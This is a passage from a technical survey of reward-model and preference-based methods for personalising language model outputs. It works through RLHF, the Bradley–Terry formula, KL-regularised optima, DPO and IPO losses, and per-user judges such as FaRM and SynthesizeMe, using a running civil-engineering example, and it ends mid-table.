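# Reward-Model and Preference-Based Methods for Personalising Language Model Outputs

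## Candidates, judges and users: the background

Personalising a language model means adjusting its responses to suit one person. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called the prompt. Companies usually offer everyone the same model, which they tune with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's choices between responses and fit a scoring model to those choices, and finally optimise the language model against the scores. Because the choices come from many people, the result reflects something like average taste. Personalised methods keep most of this procedure but change whose choices it uses.

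Average preferences are a good enough guide for some prompts, such as a question about the date of a treaty, because the answer is the same for every user. They are less useful when the answer depends on style or judgement. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) contrasts a legal professional, who may want precise and formal language, with a creative writer, who may want vivid and unconventional phrasing. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, make a similar point about requests for advice, which often have no single correct answer.

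The best evidence that people's preferences differ comes from a survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India 20 everyday chatbot prompts each, with four responses to choose from. One was a model's default response, and the researchers had selected the other three to span a range of values, such as from religious and traditional to secular. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned towards each end of these value scales. Because the survey measured values, it is weaker evidence about preferences for length or humour.

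Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, report a larger divergence, but this result needs more caution. They ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the responses of two models. From the same votes, they calculated an average correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall ranking of 0.43 under one rating method (Elo, borrowed from chess) and only 0.04 under another. These users had submitted an average of 59 distinct queries, spread over about 20 models, so each model appeared perhaps six times per user, and noise alone could explain a good part of the divergence. The rankings also compare whole models, whereas personalisation has to get individual responses right.

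A system usually knows little about the person it serves. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) assume that a user will answer a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 items, picking one preferred response per item, and their experiments use a few dozen of those choices for training. A user's past writing is another source, since their answer to a prompt and other people's answers to it form a kind of comparison. Poole and Jahanbakhsh start from a profile of the user's values. A developer can put such evidence in the prompt or retrieve relevant pieces of it for each request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts these as two families of personalisation and learning from the user's preferences as a third, which includes the methods compared here.

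### The policy and its candidates

A language model builds a response one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the cycle in *The Token Not Taken*. The model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A decoder then draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different responses.

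The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and this distribution is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of 20 tokens. It is impossible to score them all and pick the best, so the methods work from a few samples. Each response sampled from the policy for the same prompt is a *candidate*.

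A setting called *temperature* controls how varied the candidates are. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the rule, which raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 0.67 and 0.33, so the less likely token is chosen more often.

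- At T = 1 nothing changes.
- At T = 0.5 the likelier token rises to about 0.94.
- At T = 2 it falls to about 0.67.

As the sampling temperature T approaches zero, the decoder always takes the most likely token, so all the candidates come out identical. Lambert reports that common temperatures for drawing candidates are between 0.7 and 1.0, with 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

Sampled responses can differ in their tokens without differing in the things a user cares about. Zhang and Milli's team also sampled sets of four responses from 21 models, at a temperature of one, to the prompts they had used in the survey. On average, only 15% of the sets contained even one response leaning towards traditional values. Lower temperatures gave no consistent pattern. Asking a single model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values raised the share to 60%. This matters for personalisation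 because a method that selects among candidates cannot select one that the policy never produces. Thonet and colleagues list this dependence on what the policy produces among the limitations of their own approach, and note that it affects all the sampling-based training methods they tested.

### Changing the policy, and measuring the change

The simplest way to change a policy is *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer supplies prompts with example responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each token of those responses more probable. This method doesn't require scores or rejected responses.

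Adjusting every weight for every user would mean storing a full copy of the model for each of them. *Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it needs only 65,536. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for a separate model per user and proposes adapters as the way to store and switch between millions of them. It also predicts that training will change models more deeply than prompting, which can guide surface behaviour but struggles to reshape the underlying reasoning. It still expects the two to work best together, with prompts for the immediate context and training for stable tastes.

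Training on a few dozen choices can easily damage a model that was perfectly good to begin with. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the *reference model*, and measure how far training has moved away from it. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a policy P and a reference model Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y to the prompt. The value is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely give. Take a reference model with four possible responses, each with probability 0.25. If training raises one of them to 0.5 and leaves the other three with a sixth each, the divergence is about 0.14 (using natural logarithms). If training makes the policy give that one response every time, the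 divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. Several training methods work towards an objective that balances reward against this drift.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

People find it hard to score a text consistently but much easier to say which of two texts they prefer. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to take a prompt and a response and return a single score. Developers commonly build one by attaching a small scoring layer to a language model.

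The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a beats b) = sigmoid( r(a) − r(b) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 2.5 points raises it to 0.92. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score does not change the predictions, and a score of 2.0 alone does not show whether a response is good. The formula also treats choices as noisy, so a user who sometimes picks the lower-scoring response is consistent with the model.

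To train the reward model, developers collect *preference pairs*, which are two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For each pair they compute the loss −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. The loss is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point below, which leads to a stronger correction. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well. The formula assumes that a single scale underlies all the choices. This may be nearly true for one person but not for a group with opposed tastes, so a reward model trained on the group's pooled choices learns a compromise between them. A *personal reward model* gives scores that depend on the user, for instance by weighting qualities such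 as humour or detail differently for each person.

The later comparisons use a small invented example. A user who likes short, humorous explanations asks what civil engineering is. The policy can give only four answers, all equally likely, and the user's judge, here a personal reward model, has scored each one.

| Answer | Description | Probability under the policy | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
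| A | Short and funny | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| B | Short and plain | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| C | Long, with some jokes | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| D | Long and formal | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Without personalisation, the user gets one of these at random, with an average score of 0.75. The judge's scores imply, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that this user would pick A over B 73% of the time, A over C 82% and A over D 92%. Candidates are drawn independently, so a sample of four may well contain D twice and no A.

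The question about civil engineering comes from FaST, where one simulated user prefers child-friendly, concise and humorous responses. The unpersonalised model defined civil engineering as applying scientific and mathematical principles to infrastructure. After training for this user, the model's answer included an invitation to imagine building superhighways, bridges and skyscrapers.

### Judges and evaluators

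The *judge* scores or compares candidates while a method is selecting a response or training the policy. It may be a reward model or a general language model prompted for a verdict. The *evaluator* grades the finished outputs of an experiment. It can be a person, a language model or a formula that measures how much the output overlaps with something the user wrote. Many papers use "LLM-as-a-judge" for both roles, and some call the training judge an evaluator.

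The distinction between the judge used in training and the evaluator used in testing is essential for interpreting results. A policy trained on a judge's scores will do well by those scores, even where they are wrong about the user. An evaluator that plays no part in training offers at least some check on this. In FaST, the judge is a personal reward model fitted to the user's questionnaire, while a separate language model grades the outputs on a five-point scale and compares them in pairs. The users in that experiment are simulated, with GPT-4o making their choices, so the results don't show whether real people liked the outputs.

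Language models used as evaluators have known biases. They can favour longer text, text from models of their own family, or whichever response appears in a particular position (Song, 2026, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*). A judge and an evaluator can share these biases even when they are different programs. If both favour length, a method that makes responses longer will score well with both. One safeguard is to test the evaluator on cases with known answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their evaluator agreed with the labels on hand-curated responses 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value being assessed.

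### The loop and the four methods

All four methods share a loop, which Song divides into three stages. The policy generates candidates for a prompt, a judge assesses them, and the developer converts the assessments into a form that the next step can use. The methods differ mainly in that last stage.

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. *PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses numerical scores to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable, in small, clipped steps. *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT) trains the policy by supervised fine-tuning on the judge's top-rated candidates, and usually repeats the cycle with the updated policy. *Online DPO* turns judged candidates into new preference pairs and trains the policy on them with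 direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as a baseline.

Best-of-N therefore runs the loop each time the user asks something, while the other three run it beforehand and then answer with a single sample. In those three, the candidates are *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the current model or a very recent version of it. *Offline* data, such as a questionnaire whose responses another model wrote months ago, stays the same as the policy changes. Someone or something has to judge fresh data. Zhang, Huang and Niu (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, name the cost and delay of human annotation as the main limit on online training. A learned judge is one way around this limit, since no user will compare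 thousands of candidates.

A developer can also train without a judge. The questionnaire already contains chosen and rejected responses, so the developer can use supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones or ordinary offline DPO on the pairs. This is simpler, takes less compute and avoids errors from a judge that predicts the user's preferences incorrectly, but it limits training to the responses in the questionnaire. A judge is therefore worth using only if its verdicts on new candidates add something useful to the user's own few dozen choices.

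## Scores and comparisons: what each signal carries

A judge can score each candidate, rank them all, or compare just two. For the four answers about civil engineering, the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, the ranking is A, B, C, D, and a single comparison might be that A beats D.

A ranking omits the distances between answers. A user with scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and −5 would produce the same ranking, even though this user barely distinguishes the top three answers and strongly dislikes the formal one. A single comparison gives less information than a ranking. Four answers have 24 possible rankings, and learning that A beats D rules out only 12 of them. All six pairwise comparisons recover the ranking, but only if they are consistent. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, they have no ranking, and no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

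Repeated comparisons can recover the distances between scores if the choices are noisy. If the user picks A over B 73 times in 100, the Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a score difference of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. A program that always picks the higher-scoring answer does so whether the lead is 0.1 or 10, so its comparisons contain no information about the size of the lead. A questionnaire usually includes each pair only once, so the distances have to be inferred from patterns across pairs, such as how often the user chooses a funnier answer over a shorter one.

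Even an unlimited number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt would not make scores comparable across prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, treats two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. A reward model could therefore add ten points to every answer about civil engineering without changing its predictions of which answer people prefer. If a developer kept every response scoring above 1.0, the selection would depend on the prompts as much as on the responses.

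### The objective and its optimum

Most of the training methods balance reward against drift from the reference model. For a single prompt, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for response y, π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive number that sets the price of drift. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, derives the solution in a few steps:

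1. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].
2. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising Σ π(y) · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].
3. Because r(y)/β equals log exp( r(y)/β ), the bracket is the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).
4. Those last products are positive but do not add up to one. If Z is their sum, dividing each by Z gives a proper distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π‖π*) − log Z.

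Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

With β = 1, the exponentials of the four scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.61. The reference model gives every answer the same probability, so dividing each exponential by their total gives the optimal probabilities, which are about 0.60 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.13 for C and 0.05 for D. The average score rises from 0.75 to 1.46, at a KL divergence of 0.33, so the objective equals 1.13. A policy that always answered A would have an average score of 2.0 but a divergence of 1.39, so its objective would be 0.61, lower than the unchanged reference model's 0.75.

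Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the terms are divided by Z. The constant, which comparisons cannot determine, therefore has no effect on the optimal policy.

For a real language model, Z is a sum over too many possible responses to compute, so each training method has to approximate this optimum. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) stays close to the formula by applying it to a small set of candidates. It weights each candidate's current probability by the exponential of its reward, then trains the policy to match the result.

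### Differences of scale between users

Suppose a second user has the same ranking but three times the scores: 6.0, 3.0, 1.5 and −1.5. This user's optimum is quite different.

| Answer | Reference model | Optimum, original scores | Optimum, tripled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so tripling the scores has the same effect as dividing β by three. A developer who uses one β for everyone therefore in practice regularises some users much more heavily than others. In this example, the divergence from the reference model rises from 0.33 for the first user to 1.13 for the second, who almost always gets answer A.

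When two users' scores differ but rank the candidates in the same order, methods that use only the order give both users the same result. Best-of-N returns the same answer from the same candidates, rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the same answers if it selects by rank, and a judge that always names the higher-scoring answer produces the same preference pairs for DPO. PPO trains on the scores themselves, so the difference affects it.

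It isn't clear whether a developer should remove differences of scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the second user picks A over B 95% of the time and the first user 73%, so larger scores can mean that a user chooses more consistently. They can also result from how the developer fitted the reward model, for instance with weaker regularisation. A few dozen choices are rarely enough to tell which explanation is right. Rescaling every user's scores to the same spread would correct for the fitting but also hide real differences in consistency.

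### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for the optimum gives a policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to give a reward for any policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging produces

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

For answer A, the first term is log(0.598/0.25), or 0.87, and log Z is 1.13. Together they give the original score of 2.0. The sum Z is still infeasible to compute for a real language model, but it depends only on the prompt, so log Z cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only that difference.

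What remains, β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), is the *implicit reward*. It measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to give a response. Putting it into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

−log sigmoid( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

Computing the DPO loss takes only the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model, and training does not have to generate text. Offline and online DPO use the same loss and differ only in where the pairs come from.

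At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the user chose A over D, and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of D. With β = 1, the gap between the implicit rewards becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same change produces a gap of only 0.14 and a loss of 0.63. A small β therefore allows more drift from the reference model, because the probabilities must change much more to reduce the loss by the same amount.

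Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by sigmoid(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). In the example with β = 1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model's text degenerate. The weight depends on how badly the policy currently orders the pair, not on how strongly the user felt about it. The data records slight and strong preferences in the same way, and Lambert lists this equal treatment of pairs among DPO's weaknesses.

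Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap. Suppose training lowers A from 0.25 to 0.10 and D from 0.25 to 0.01. With β = 1, the loss is only about 0.10, even though the user's preferred answer has become less likely. B and C, which were not in the pair, now share the remaining 0.89. In a real model, the probability can move to responses that no one has compared. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both responses lose probability and the rejected one loses more, and notes that its practical impact is not well understood.

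### When one answer always wins

If the user picks A over D 92% of the time, the average DPO loss over many such choices is lowest when the implicit rewards are about 2.5 apart. If a judge prefers A every time, no finite gap minimises the loss, whatever the value of β. The loss is 0.079 at a gap of 2.5, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it continues to fall as the probability of D approaches zero. A larger β slows the decline in D's probability, but the probability still approaches zero.

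Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples create this problem even when the user's true preferences are moderate. If someone prefers one answer 80% of the time, three independent choices will all favour it about half the time. The problem is especially relevant to personalisation because a questionnaire that shows each pair once always produces unanimous data, since the chosen response won its only comparison.

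A reward model fitted to the same data should, in principle, also have infinite score differences, but developers usually regularise reward models, which makes them underfit and give finite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects two-stage training, because the KL penalty still has an effect when the reward is finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Stopping training early is one practical substitute.

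Their remedy is *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). Two-stage training and DPO both, in effect, maximise the log-odds of being preferred, which are unbounded. IPO maximises the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed one, so the KL penalty never becomes negligible. For a preference pair, the loss is

( log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) − 1/(2β) )².

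The squared term sets a target for the gap, which is 0.5 when β = 1, and going past it raises the loss again. If training on the pair A and D left B and C untouched, A would end at about 0.31 and D at 0.19. Under DPO, A would continue towards 0.5 and D towards zero. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes as a further advantage that IPO's objective does not assume the Bradley–Terry formula, so it can accommodate cyclic preferences.

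*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed target, a set improvement over the reference model, may be too small to put a pair in the right order. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.1 and D a probability of 0.5, a perfect IPO fit with β = 1 still leaves D about three times as likely as A. Personalisation often requires reversing the reference model's ranking, as when a user wants something that the model rarely writes.

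### A reward model first, or the pairs directly

A developer can either fit a reward model to the preference pairs and train the policy against it, or train the policy directly on the pairs with offline DPO. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual argument for DPO, that a poor reward model can seriously damage the policy. Another argument, from information theory, is that a reward model fitted to the pairs cannot contain more information about the user than the pairs do, and using it to score new responses adds none.

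Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. The most important condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. The proof also assumes perfect optimisation, and the version with a reference model assumes that the language model can represent the ideal policy.

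They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same data, starting model and training algorithm (DPO) for both routes. For the two-stage version, they drew 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and worst. Despite the theorem, the two-stage version performed better. It also further improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human choices.

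Their preferred explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than writing. In their example of a maze, a few successful routes, each preferred to anything else, are enough to learn what a good route looks like, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. If fitting a reward model tends to find a simple rule, later training only has to search among policies that are best for simple rules.

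To test this, they used two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. One was writing two-word summaries. The other scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written summary in the same order, so a good judge would need to know that summary almost word for word. The two-stage advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most on the first task and vanished on the second. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the main experiment made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that the extra generated data caused the advantage. These results fit the explanation well, but they come from one family of small models and one kind of task. The two-word and ROUGE-L tasks may also differ from ordinary summarisation in other ways.

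In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study models that are too limited to represent what they should learn. They assume Bradley–Terry choices, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measure a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both routes reach the optimum | Offline DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
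| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

If the reward model is correct, two-stage training can find the best policy available to a limited model, whereas DPO fits the preference pairs directly and may find a worse one. If the reward model is wrong, two-stage training optimises the policy for the wrong reward, and DPO avoids this error because it doesn't use a reward model. When the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

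Their experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with another model's scores standing in for the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. The results matched the theory. They also multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and found that online DPO fell further behind two-stage training as the scale increased. So methods that never use the size of a score directly can still perform worse when the underlying differences in reward are large.

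Shi and colleagues find that the reward model has a further advantage when data is limited. It only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose its first token according to everything that might follow. The policy's target therefore depends on both the user's taste and the reference model's output distribution. A taste that depends on a few features may be simple to express as a reward but complicated to express as a policy.

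The proof is for an artificial task with two-token responses, in which k out of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks like k·log(d)/n, and DPO's like d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, this is 69/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The proof that DPO can do no better applies only when n is at least about d², or a million comparisons in this example. The reward model's better rate also relies on an estimator that is impractical to compute. The theorem therefore doesn't directly predict results for a user with a few dozen choices. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, however, the reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

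*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that are weighted sums of features and policies that have a matching form. With n comparisons, the error of two-stage training shrinks like √(d_R/n) and that of DPO like d_P/(βn), where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. If both numbers are 100 and β is 1, the two rates are equal at about 100 comparisons. At 10,000 comparisons, the rate is 0.1 for two-stage training and 0.01 for DPO. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of those features, two-stage training has an extra error that more data cannot remove, while lowering β as the data grows can reduce DPO's extra error.

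For a single user, these results mostly favour fitting a reward model first. The user supplies a few dozen choices, while even a small adapter has tens of thousands of parameters per weight matrix. A personal reward model that only weights a handful of qualities has far fewer. Shi and colleagues also argue that tastes often depend on a few factors, and cite earlier work in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. But the chosen qualities may leave out what this user cares about, in which case more choices will not help. All three analyses also assume a single underlying reward, which is easier to accept for one user than for a crowd.

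### Adding the reason to the pair

A preference pair records which response someone chose but not why. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, try to infer the reason and then train with offline DPO. One of their examples is a question about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people prefer a direct answer, but a practical person might prefer the rejected response because it also explains how to package the brownies.

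Their method has two stages. First, Llama 3.1 405B takes a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and generates a short description, or persona, of someone who would prefer the chosen one. The researchers then train an 8-billion-parameter model on the prompt and persona together, first by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then by DPO. The loss is the usual one, except that every probability depends on the persona as well as the prompt. When using the model, people describe their own needs, so a single model can serve everyone and nobody has to train a reward model.

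The inferred personas were mostly convincing. When GPT-4o judged which response a person fitting the description would prefer, it picked the intended one 91% of the time. It was nearly as accurate with personas written to explain the rejected responses. Three PhD students found those personas plausible too, but thought they would apply to fewer people. Because the rejected responses were lower in quality on average, the researchers left these personas out of training and used them as a harder test.

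The main comparison was with ordinary DPO, which was given the same persona in the prompt but never trained on personas. A language-model evaluator rated the persona-trained model better for personalisation in 45.8% of cases and ordinary DPO better in 26.7%, with the rest tied. For general quality, the figures were 39.3% and 31.5%. The combined advantage was larger on personas inferred from rejected responses than on those inferred from chosen ones, which suggests that ordinary DPO had adapted to common needs and had trouble with unusual ones. However, the evaluator is not very reliable, since it agreed with two of the researchers on only 62% of personalisation judgements.

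Eight students also wrote 144 personas and rated the responses to them. Persona training clearly improved personalisation on prompts from one dataset, without making the responses worse at answering the question. Gains on the other dataset were small. These ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores, though eight students are a narrow group.

The training pairs came from general datasets, so the study does not test whether DPO can learn one person's taste from that person's own choices. Each persona also comes from a single pair, which is too little to show that someone wants short answers about the news and long ones about food. When given misleading or irrelevant personas, the trained model could follow them too closely and produce inaccurate or biased answers.

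## How a judge learns one user's taste

A few dozen choices are not enough to train an ordinary reward model well, even where theory favours fitting one first. Most designs therefore add other information, such as other users' choices, a fixed list of qualities, or a language model's guesses about the reasons for the user's choices.

### A separate reward model for each user

The most direct approach is to train a separate reward model for each user, on that user's choices alone, to score responses. These models are prone to overfitting. Thonet and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on 50 questions per simulated user, with four possible responses to each question. The model picked the user's choice for 99.8% of the training questions but only 70.9% of new ones. Random guessing would get 25%. Training a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights lowered accuracy on the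 training questions to 86.1% but left accuracy on new questions almost unchanged, at 71.0%.

### One shared model that takes the user as an input

A shared model can learn from everyone's choices if it also receives an input that identifies the user. The simplest version puts a user ID in front of the prompt. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two more elaborate versions.

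*Personalized RM* learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each user and feeds it to the reward model together with the prompt. For each preference pair, the training loss is

−α · log P(chosen beats rejected | this user) − (1 − α) · log P(chosen beats rejected | generic user),

where α is between 0 and 1. If the model gives the choice a probability of 0.9 for this user and 0.6 for the generic user, the loss with α = 0.5 is about 0.31. The second term trains the model to predict choices without knowing who made them, so it learns shared preferences from all the data and the embedding only has to capture the differences. A new user has no embedding, however, and the method needs further training to produce one.

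*Variational preference learning* (VPL) computes the user's representation instead of storing it. An encoder network converts some of the user's preference pairs into a latent variable, a short list of numbers that represents their taste. A decoder network uses these numbers to score new responses. VPL can therefore adapt to a new user from a few pairs without retraining, although the developer still needs many other users' choices to train the two networks. *Group preference optimization* (GPO) similarly uses a small network to predict a user's later choices from embeddings of earlier ones.

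### A weighted sum of readable qualities

FaRM (feature-aware reward model), the judge in FaST, learns only 20 numbers per user. GPT-4o first reads the whole questionnaire, without anyone's choices, and lists 20 qualities on which the responses differ. A small language model then rates every response on each quality from 1 to 5. FaRM averages the possible ratings according to their probabilities, so if the model considers 4 and 5 equally likely, the rating is 4.5. The score that user u would give response r to question q is

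R_u(q, r) = λ₁ · φ₁(q, r) + … + λ₂₀ · φ₂₀(q, r),

where each φ is the rating on one quality and each λ is the weight that this user gives it. Two qualities are enough to reproduce the scores in the civil engineering example, with a weight of 0.5 on humour and −0.25 on length.

| Answer | Humour | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, short and funny | 4.5 | 1 | 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.0 |
| B, short and plain | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 − 0.25 = 1.0 |
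| C, long, with some jokes | 3.5 | 5 | 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.5 |
| D, long and formal | 1.5 | 5 | 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5 |

Each question offers several responses, so FaRM uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that handles more than two options. The probability of choosing a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' scores, which gives A a 60% chance here. FaRM fits the weights by maximising the total log-probability of the user's actual choices.

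Fitting a user's weights is a convex problem. For each question, the loss is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex in the weights, minus the score of the chosen response, which is linear in them. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent moves towards the best fit from any starting point. Fitting the weights for eight users took about 7 seconds on a single-CPU machine, compared with about 50 minutes on an A100 graphics processor for ordinary reward models.

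FaRM predicted 75.3% of choices on new questions from ELIP, the dataset that includes the civil engineering question. The better of the two fully trained reward models predicted 72.0%. On a fantasy role-playing dataset with three options per question, the figures were 69.4% and 63.9%. FaRM's training accuracy on ELIP was only 80.6%, so it overfitted far less than the fully trained models, and its accuracy stayed high with as few as 16 questions. The ELIP users may suit FaRM unusually well, though, because they differ in just three easily recognised ways (expertise, detail and tone), and GPT-4o both simulated their choices and listed the qualities.

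### A starting point learned from other users

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also score responses with a weighted sum, but they learn both the features and the starting weights from other users. Their training procedure repeatedly imitates the arrival of a new user. It takes one user's choices, adjusts the starting weights with a single gradient step on a tenth of them, and tests the adjusted weights on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the features to improve the test result, paying more attention to users whose choices it predicts badly. After this *meta-learning*, adapting to a real new user takes one step or a few:

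w_u = w₀ − η · (gradient of the user's loss at w₀),

where w₀ is the learned starting point and η is the step size.

The method works with only two features, which have no readable meaning. Suppose they were humour and length, with starting weights of 0.2 and 0, and that the user picks A over D. Before the update, the model gives this choice a probability of 65%. After an update with a step size of 0.1, the weights are about 0.31 and −0.14, and the probability rises to 82%. Both weights change because A is funnier and shorter than D, and the choice doesn't show which difference mattered.

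### A language model with a persona

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call this ambiguity the problem of preference attribution. Their method, SynthesizeMe, uses a language model to propose reasons for the user's choices and then tests them. It typically works from 5 to 15 preference pairs per user:

1. The model explains and predicts the user's choices, and the method discards explanations that led to wrong predictions. It does this ten times and keeps the set that best predicts other choices by the same user.
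2. The model turns the surviving explanations into a written persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method selects the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The persona and examples become the prompt for a judge that reads two responses and picks the one this user would prefer. Because the judge only compares pairs, picking one of 16 candidates takes a knockout tournament of 15 comparisons, and PPO would need a way to convert the judge's choices into numerical rewards.

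The personas captured a little about the users. Participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses in their own conversations, had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. With a 70-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini judged that 56% of the personas matched their own user's statement, while 46 to 47% matched a random user's.

| Design | Data from the user in these experiments | Needs other users' choices? | Returns |
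|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 50 to 64 questions (overfits); better with thousands of pairs | No | Scores |
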